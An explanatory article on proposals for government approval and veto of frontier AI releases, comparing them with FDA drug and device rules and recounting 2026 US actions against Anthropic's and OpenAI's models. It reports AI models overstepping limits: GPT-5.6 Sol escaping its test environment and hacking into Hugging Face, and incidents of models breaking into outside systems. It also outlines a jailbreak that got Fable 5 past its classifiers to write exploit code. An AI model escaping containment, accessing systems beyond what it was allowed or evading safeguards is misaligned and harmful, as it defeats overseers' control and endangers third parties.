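# Government approval and veto over the release of frontier AI models

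## What government approval before release means, and how the FDA does it

Government approval of frontier AI, which writers on AI policy call pre-deployment approval, is a proposed rule that would bar developers from releasing a highly capable AI model until a public authority agreed. The authority's veto would let it refuse a release or reverse one already made. Advocates most often model the idea on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the US. No federal statute gives any agency this power over AI models, though members of Congress worked on several bills in 2026 to create some version of it.

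A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, repair a computer program and answer a question about chemistry, and that other companies can build products on top of it. US policymakers set the threshold for a frontier model in different ways. A 2025 California law sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, federal agencies use classified benchmarks of a model's skill in cyber operations to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill now before Congress, would let a cabinet secretary define "advanced" AI and change the threshold as the technology improves,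 according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

"Release" needs defining too. A company normally uses a new model internally for some time before anyone outside sees it, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before offering it to the public, according to chief executive Sam Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). The company may then grant limited release to selected outside users, or general access through an app or a programming interface. In both cases the model stays on computers the company controls, so its staff can watch for misuse and cut people off. Alternatively, the company can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model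 once people have copies, so the power to reverse a release is much less useful for these models. A rule that takes effect only at general access does not cover internal use.

### The ladder of powers

Governments can intervene without vetoing a release. The mildest power is notification, which requires a developer to tell officials what it is building. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that regulators require companies to report large training runs before starting them.

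Testing goes a step further. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to covered models for 30 days before release. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a disclaimer in the order that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Officials can learn what a model can do from tests and audits, but on their own these leave the decision to release it with the developer.

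An emergency order lets officials stop a particular model they find dangerous, but release otherwise needs no permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill along these lines in October 2026. The bill would limit federal action to imminent and catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

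Approval of each model, the FDA's method, is the next level up, and licensing the firm is the level above that. A licensing authority decides who may do the work at all, so it can halt a company's unreleased projects as well as its products by revoking its license. The Ban Superintelligence Act proposes this kind of licensing. As Wilkins describes the bill, AI companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced systems, and would have to open their data centers and digital systems to the department's secretary. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

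These powers differ mainly in two choices made when the law is drafted. The first is who bears the burden of proof. Either officials must show that a model is dangerous, or the developer must show that it is safe. This choice matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody has a good test for some hazard, officials who bear the burden cannot act, while a developer who bears it cannot release the model. The second choice is the default, which determines whether the developer may release the model if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline.

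| Power | Who must prove what | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nobody; the developer only reports | The model ships |
| Testing or audit | Nobody; officials or auditors gather evidence | The model ships, after any test period |
| Emergency order | Officials must show danger | The model stays available |
| Approval of each model | The developer must show safety | The statute decides; under US drug law, the product waits |
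| Licensing of the firm | The firm must show that it is fit to hold a license | A new firm cannot start; a licensed firm carries on |

Who has to prove safety is a separate question from what happens if the agency doesn't decide in time. Congress could require developers to prove a model is safe but let them release it if the agency misses its deadline, which would give a short-staffed agency a weak veto. If developers have to wait for a decision instead, officials can block a model by delay, without ever having to defend a refusal. A headline about a bill may therefore not show which power the bill contains. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want federal authority to block unsafe models. That authority could be an emergency order or an approval rule, depending on whether a developer has to wait for an answer.

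### How a drug wins approval

Congress gave the FDA its power over medicines gradually, mostly after disasters. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), a law review article that did much to bring the FDA comparison into AI policy, recounts this history. A 1906 act set purity and labeling rules but let companies sell almost anything that contained no narcotics. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress required companies to submit new drugs for a safety review before sale.

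Under the 1938 act, a company's application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days, though the FDA "could refuse to allow" this, in the words of a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. Doctors could also give patients an unreviewed drug in any quantity as long as they called the work an experiment. When an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA held up the application for a year, during which doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the company had already handed out tens of thousands of doses in the United States as "experimental" supplies, Tutt notes, and some American children were born with disabilities as a result.

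In 1962 Congress tightened control of drug trials, required proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and reversed the default, so that a drug now stays off the market if the FDA does not act on its application. The statute, as published on GovInfo, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce "unless an approval of an application" is in effect.

The modern procedure starts with laboratory and animal studies. The company, or sponsor, then files an investigational new drug application, which reports those results and describes the proposed human trials. An ethics panel called an institutional review board must also approve the plan. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, the sponsor cannot recruit participants until 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or until it has met the agency's requests. If the agency raises no objection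 in that time, a trial on a limited number of volunteers can begin, but the drug cannot go on sale unless the agency approves it.

Trials normally run in three phases, and researchers expose more people to the drug only as they gather more evidence about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives typical sizes for each phase. In phase 1, researchers test the drug on fewer than 100 people over several months to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease, for up to two years, to see whether it works and what side effects appear. In phase 3, they enroll up to 3,000 volunteers for one to four years to measure the benefit with more confidence and catch less common harms.

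The sponsor then files a new drug application containing full reports of its investigations, details of manufacture and the proposed label. The burden of proof is on the sponsor, so the FDA may refuse a drug without finding that it does harm. It may do so because it "has insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", a ground that a federal appeals court recited in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*. The 2012 edition of the FDA's regulations adds that the agency may refuse if the sponsor has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable".

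The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. Congress defined the phrase in 1962 as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its maker claims (quoted in full in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, 1970, on Justia). "Well-controlled" means that researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so that they can tell its effect from ordinary recovery. The FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, until Congress in 1997 allowed it to accept one trial with confirming evidence. The maker has to prove effectiveness only under the conditions of use on the label. For example, it may have to show that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults at a given dose, but it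 does not have to prove that the drug works for uses it does not claim.

FDA staff review the file and may inspect the company's records and sites. For difficult cases the agency can call an advisory committee, whose members may come from universities, patient and consumer groups, and industry. Only the scientifically qualified members may vote, and their vote does not bind the FDA. Since 1992 companies have also paid user fees, and in return the FDA aims to review a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six. For most drugs that contain a new active ingredient, it has a further 60 days at the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that mandatory fees supplied about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget in 2023. The targets put pressure on reviewers, but if the FDA misses one, the company still cannot sell the drug without approval. Economists have long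 tried to measure how much such waiting harms patients.

The FDA has faster routes for drugs that treat serious illnesses. Its *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes accelerated development, under which the agency can approve a drug based on its effect on a "surrogate endpoint". This is a measurement, such as tumor size or the amount of virus in the blood, that doctors expect to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. Surrogate endpoints provide earlier but less direct evidence of a drug's benefit.

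After approval, companies must report adverse events, and the government may withdraw the approval if new and existing information together provide too little evidence that the drug works. The law, in a provision that a court quotes on Justia, requires the government to give notice and offer a hearing first. As an emergency backstop, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately and hold the hearing afterward if he or she finds an imminent hazard to the public.

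### Devices and aircraft

Few medical devices face a review this demanding. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most Class III products, such as implants that keep a patient alive, need full premarket approval. The agency must find "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker seeks clearance under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kind of safety question. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a chain of clearances can lead back decades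 to a device that nobody tested in a clinical trial.

Section 510(k) began in 1976 as a notification rule. A maker informed the FDA and could start selling after 90 days if it heard nothing. In 1990 Congress required companies to wait for the agency's order, which made notification a kind of approval. Most medical software takes one of the lighter routes, and only about 2 percent falls in Class III, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. An AI regulator would face a similar choice with each new version of a model, between examining it from scratch and examining only how it differs from the last one.

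Some proposals for AI borrow from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design. Engineers from the agency and the manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, which consists of the published safety standards the design must meet and any "special conditions" the FAA writes for novel features those standards don't cover. The company then shows that the design meets each requirement through calculation, ground tests and flight tests. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals, and if a defect turns up in service, the FAA can order every operator to fix it or stop flying the aircraft. As with drugs, the company bears the burden of proof, and the product is prohibited until the agency approves it. But aviation engineers check a design against existing written requirements, such as the load a wing must bear, while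 drug reviewers look at what happened to patients. The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf, a practice that came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### How the idea reached AI

Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, wrote five years before ChatGPT and had in mind self-driving cars, stock trading and the power grid. He imagined an agency whose powers could range from setting standards, to requiring disclosure, to approving the most opaque and dangerous algorithms before sale. One of his sample standards would require a self-driving system to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a number he took from American roads in 2012. The agency could approve a system for highways only and punish anyone who used it elsewhere. Like the drug law, his proposal assumes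 a product with a stated use and failures that regulators can count.

The idea reached a wide audience at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a critic of the AI industry, asked for "a safety review like we used with the FDA prior to widespread deployment" and a monitoring agency that could recall products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, along with safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. In his written testimony, he used the looser phrase "licensing or registration requirements". He also told the senators that he wanted the scheme for far more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate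 particular uses of AI.

Researchers soon also disagreed about whether to require approval for the underlying model or the finished application. The Ada Lovelace Institute, after interviews with 20 experts, judged general-purpose models to be at least as complex as Class III devices, and more novel. It called for approval of the model itself, with the burden of proof on developers, and a second approval for high-risk applications. A month later the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group in New York, argued that FDA methods work best on the finished application. For the underlying model, it said the problem of "how to identify in advance the universe of possible harms" might be intractable, and suggested that the rules for systemic risk in finance might be a better guide.

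Whether to require approval for a model or for its applications depends on the harm. An AI medical adviser should be tested in the clinic, where someone can compare its advice with a doctor's. But a model that could help a stranger build a weapon is dangerous before anyone turns it into an application, and only an approval requirement for the model itself would catch it. The table below covers approval of models.

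| Feature | Drugs | Frontier models | The analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | Patients cannot judge a drug's safety for themselves | Users cannot either, and developers often cannot predict failures | Fits |
| Who holds the evidence | The company runs the trials, and the FDA can demand the data | The developer runs most of the tests and controls access to the model | Fits |
| Fixed product | The approved pill keeps the same formula | Developers keep updating models, and outsiders can retrain open-weight ones | Strains |
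| Known use | The label names a disease, a dose and a group of patients | One model serves millions of purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw | Strains |
| Measurable endpoint | Researchers count deaths, strokes or recoveries | Testers can measure some dangerous abilities, but have no agreed measure of overall safety | Strains |
| No use before approval | Only trial participants, and a few patients under special exceptions, take the drug | The developer's own staff may use the model widely before any release | Strains |

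## How Washington came to hold back AI models in 2026

The US government has delayed frontier models only during a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Congress had passed no statute for this purpose, so officials relied on other means. In June the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model.

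### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic restricted the first of these models on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company offered the model only to selected organizations, for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. The announcement set off the process that led to that summer's executive order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress.

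President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but put it off. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The United States was ahead in AI, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

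He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. An editor's note to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the scheme's drafters must consult.

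The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the classified cyber benchmarking and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the benchmarking, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was weak at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Under the voluntary framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model before the public does.

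*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) counts the 30 days back from the date the developer releases the model to those trusted partners. Press reports generally described the period as a review before public release, which may come later. The order sets no test that a model has to pass and no penalty for a company that does not take part, and it does not say what should happen if the agencies find something alarming. Its last section says it creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials took longer than 30 days.

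The administration presented all this as cooperation. In a statement quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, spokeswoman Liz Huston described a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise stresses innovation, stronger cyber defenses and American leadership. Just Security, a national security law site, pointed out that the president had little choice about making the arrangement voluntary, because to require permits he would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

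### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break through these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

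The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could still lawfully use both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

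Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials offered only verbal evidence. The company worked out that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

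Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion because its main product was off the market, but the comparison is simple and others with the report could repeat it. The government's technical case is harder to judge. Just Security noted in an early analysis that officials had published neither the order nor the reasons for it.

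Part of the disagreement was over how serious a jailbreak must be to justify recalling a model. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It argued that the Amazon technique got past the blocks only on requests within this margin and did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. It distinguished such minor breaches from a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior and which nobody had yet found for Fable 5. It also said that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Commerce had announced no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be, so Anthropic could not show that it had met one.

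The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export license for a particular transaction. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It gave two legal grounds in this letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence services.

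Both grounds were weak for this purpose. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law. The military intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. But Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking skill gave the government some factual basis for its worry.

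In a letter dated June 18 and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked what criteria Commerce was using, how long a determination would take, who in the administration could restore access, and whether other developers should expect the same treatment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

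On June 26 a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while the more heavily protected version stayed off. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who would use the model, but it would be odd under an FDA-style review of the product itself.

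Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model. It also stops more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The finding is strange given the recall, because the old safeguards were the ones in place when Commerce stepped in.

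The terms went well beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose any malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and a "significant" share of its computing power for their research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find.

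Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits how this export dispute ended. Officials began as they would under an emergency order. But once the letter took effect, the process worked in practice as it would under a drug approval law: Anthropic had to satisfy officials before the model could return, and the model stayed offline if they did nothing.

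### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 came back for selected users, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the government the model and its launch plans, and the government asked the company to start with a small group of partners, whose identities OpenAI shared with officials. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI's announcement described it as a "short-term step" while the company helped the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models. On July 8, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

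There was no license requirement this time, at least none that either side made public, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. Accounts differ on how far officials controlled the list of early users. OpenAI said it had shared the names. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the administration had approved the partners, and Stratfor, an intelligence firm, wrote in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the government had vetted them. The order signed on June 2 envisaged that developers and officials would choose trusted partners together, but the framework for this did not exist yet.

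The agencies finished that framework in early August, roughly on the 60-day schedule, but the White House decided not to publish it, and the text was still secret in mid-October. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press suggested that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers could tell whether they faced a review.

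The secrecy also makes it hard to know what happened to later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An outsider cannot tell from an ordinary product launch whether officials tested the model and were satisfied, asked for changes, or were not involved.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Adam Conner, who wrote its article as well as the list of open questions, concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the sequence of steps did. Commerce showed that it could take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. It restored access after the company had changed the model and accepted conditions on future releases. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI gave up its planned launch when officials merely asked. Conner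 concludes that every developer now works under an implicit threat, and that this makes the word "voluntary" in the order misleading.

Strictly speaking, what Conner describes is closer to approving each model than to licensing firms, since nobody needs a permit to develop AI. The conditions on Anthropic's future releases, though, lean toward supervising the whole company.

Much of the criticism concerns the lack of rules more than the power itself. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that officials working in secret could favor one company over its rival, or give one political party's staff early access and refuse the other's. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.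 He thought the Trump administration had overreacted to predictable risks because it had dismissed them earlier and not hired the experts it needed. Stratfor instead warned that holding back American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Anthropic said on the day of the recall that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

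Some evidence also supports the administration's account. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the government acted against Anthropic under separate export powers, for a stated national security purpose. Mayer Brown thinks the letter could be read narrowly, as an attempt to deal with the hacking abilities of two unusual models rather than a claim of authority over AI in general. Both holds were short and ended with the model on general release.

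The critics' argument is weakest on OpenAI's motives. Given the timing, the company probably had Anthropic's experience in mind, but it was already talking to officials about its launch and said that the limited release was the best route to wider availability. It may have complied out of fear or because it wanted a good working relationship, and it would probably have given the same public explanation either way. Anthropic's case is clearer because the government used legal compulsion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

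The two cases show that the executive branch can halt an American company's hosted model very quickly if the company obeys. It is unclear whether a court would uphold such an order against a developer that fought it. There is also no good evidence that either hold prevented an attack. According to Anthropic's figures, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The visible gains were a better classifier and closer cooperation with government testers. Officials may know of dangers they have not disclosed, which outsiders cannot assess.

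The two cases are also a poor guide to how long an ordinary approval system would take. Cabinet-level officials handled one or two famous models at a time, under heavy press attention, whereas a permanent agency would have a queue. Both models were American, ran on servers their makers controlled, and raised concerns about hacking, a skill testers can measure fairly directly. One company was fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so it is hard to separate the government's view of the model from its view of the company.

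### The September accord and the SI Force

By September the administration had moved toward self-regulation, even though companies had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into outside computer systems. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to protections against models getting into systems unexpectedly.

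The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out a stricter regime. Among its supporters, Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

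A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is in charge of carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. These areas go beyond the hacking tests in the June order.

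On December 3 the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to check, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

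All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the published commitments requires a company to delay a release until its auditor is satisfied.

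## The case for a legal power to refuse release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a number of AI safety researchers are among those who want a legal veto. They object that voluntary promises leave the decision to release a model with the company that gains most from it. Anthropic supports a limited version of the veto. The argument for a veto depends on whom a bad release would hurt, what developers know that others don't, how competition affects developers' decisions, and which mistakes can't be undone.

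### Why the developer should not have the last word

A patient whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have heard of the model the attacker used, whereas anyone who takes a new medicine has agreed to take it. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on someone who took no part in the deal between seller and customer.

A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a decision to release. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the gain. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is about $1 billion and the release looks profitable.

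Lawsuits cannot close this gap, because no court can collect more than the company has. Some libertarian writers would still rely on liability, self-regulation and similar tools. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reply that a country can use several tools at once, as medicine and other fields already combine approval rules with liability. The case for a veto is strongest for catastrophes and much weaker for ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice, which a large company can pay for.

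Members of Congress already have an example of harm to outsiders who had not chosen to take the risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The example gives only limited support for a veto over release, because the break-in began in a test, and a rule that took effect only when OpenAI offered the model to the public would not have applied.

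Developers also know far more about their models than anyone who might want to check them. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, a coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for Family Studies and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the letter. The coalition wanted binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, inside or outside the firm.

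They did not ask for a veto. Secrecy is a good reason to force companies to disclose what they know, but the case for a veto also depends on the claim that a company might release a model despite knowing of a danger.

Competition is the usual explanation for why a developer might release a model too early. If one developer spends three extra months on safety tests, its customers can move to a rival that did not. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chief executives can slow their own companies without outside help, so the request suggests that the signers think slowing down alone would put their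 companies at too great a disadvantage or achieve too little. This evidence is indirect, since the statement was about AI that builds AI and did not mention release dates. A veto would remove the competitive penalty for caution among the companies it covered, though it might not reach foreign rivals.

Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and on foreign interference online, and that this failed both times. The precedent supports some kind of regulation. It less clearly supports approval before release, because the harms of social media built up over years and a reviewer in 2006 would have found little.

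Whether officials can reverse a mistaken release depends on the kind of model. They can cut short a bad release if the model runs on its maker's servers, as the recall of Fable 5 showed, but they cannot recall an open-weight model, or a hosted model's weights once someone has stolen them. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this risk of theft with the case of a failed drug, which few people would want to steal. A recall also cannot undo some harms, such as a pathogen that the model has already helped someone design. The case for deciding before release is therefore strong for open-weight models and for models that could help make biological weapons, but weaker for a hosted model whose misuse the company's staff can see and stop.

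The recall of Fable 5 gave supporters another argument. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI systems. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. Officials have shown that they will stop a model that alarms them, even without a law written for that purpose. A statute could at least specify the grounds for doing so and how a company can appeal. But a law authorizing emergency orders would address this complaint just as well as one requiring approval before release.

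In *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly to develop one. Supporters can also cite polls. The same passage cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Lieu's office reports that 86 percent of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll wanted a guaranteed way to shut systems down. Shutdown is an emergency power, which may be why it drew more support. Neither figure measures whether people would accept a longer wait for new models.

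### How a veto changes what companies test

Carpenter and Ezell, both of Harvard, think that people discussing the FDA pay too much attention to its power to refuse approval and too little to the testing it requires. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests before a company may take its next step and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Many laws have only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, made developers report certain test results but did not make release depend on them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other.

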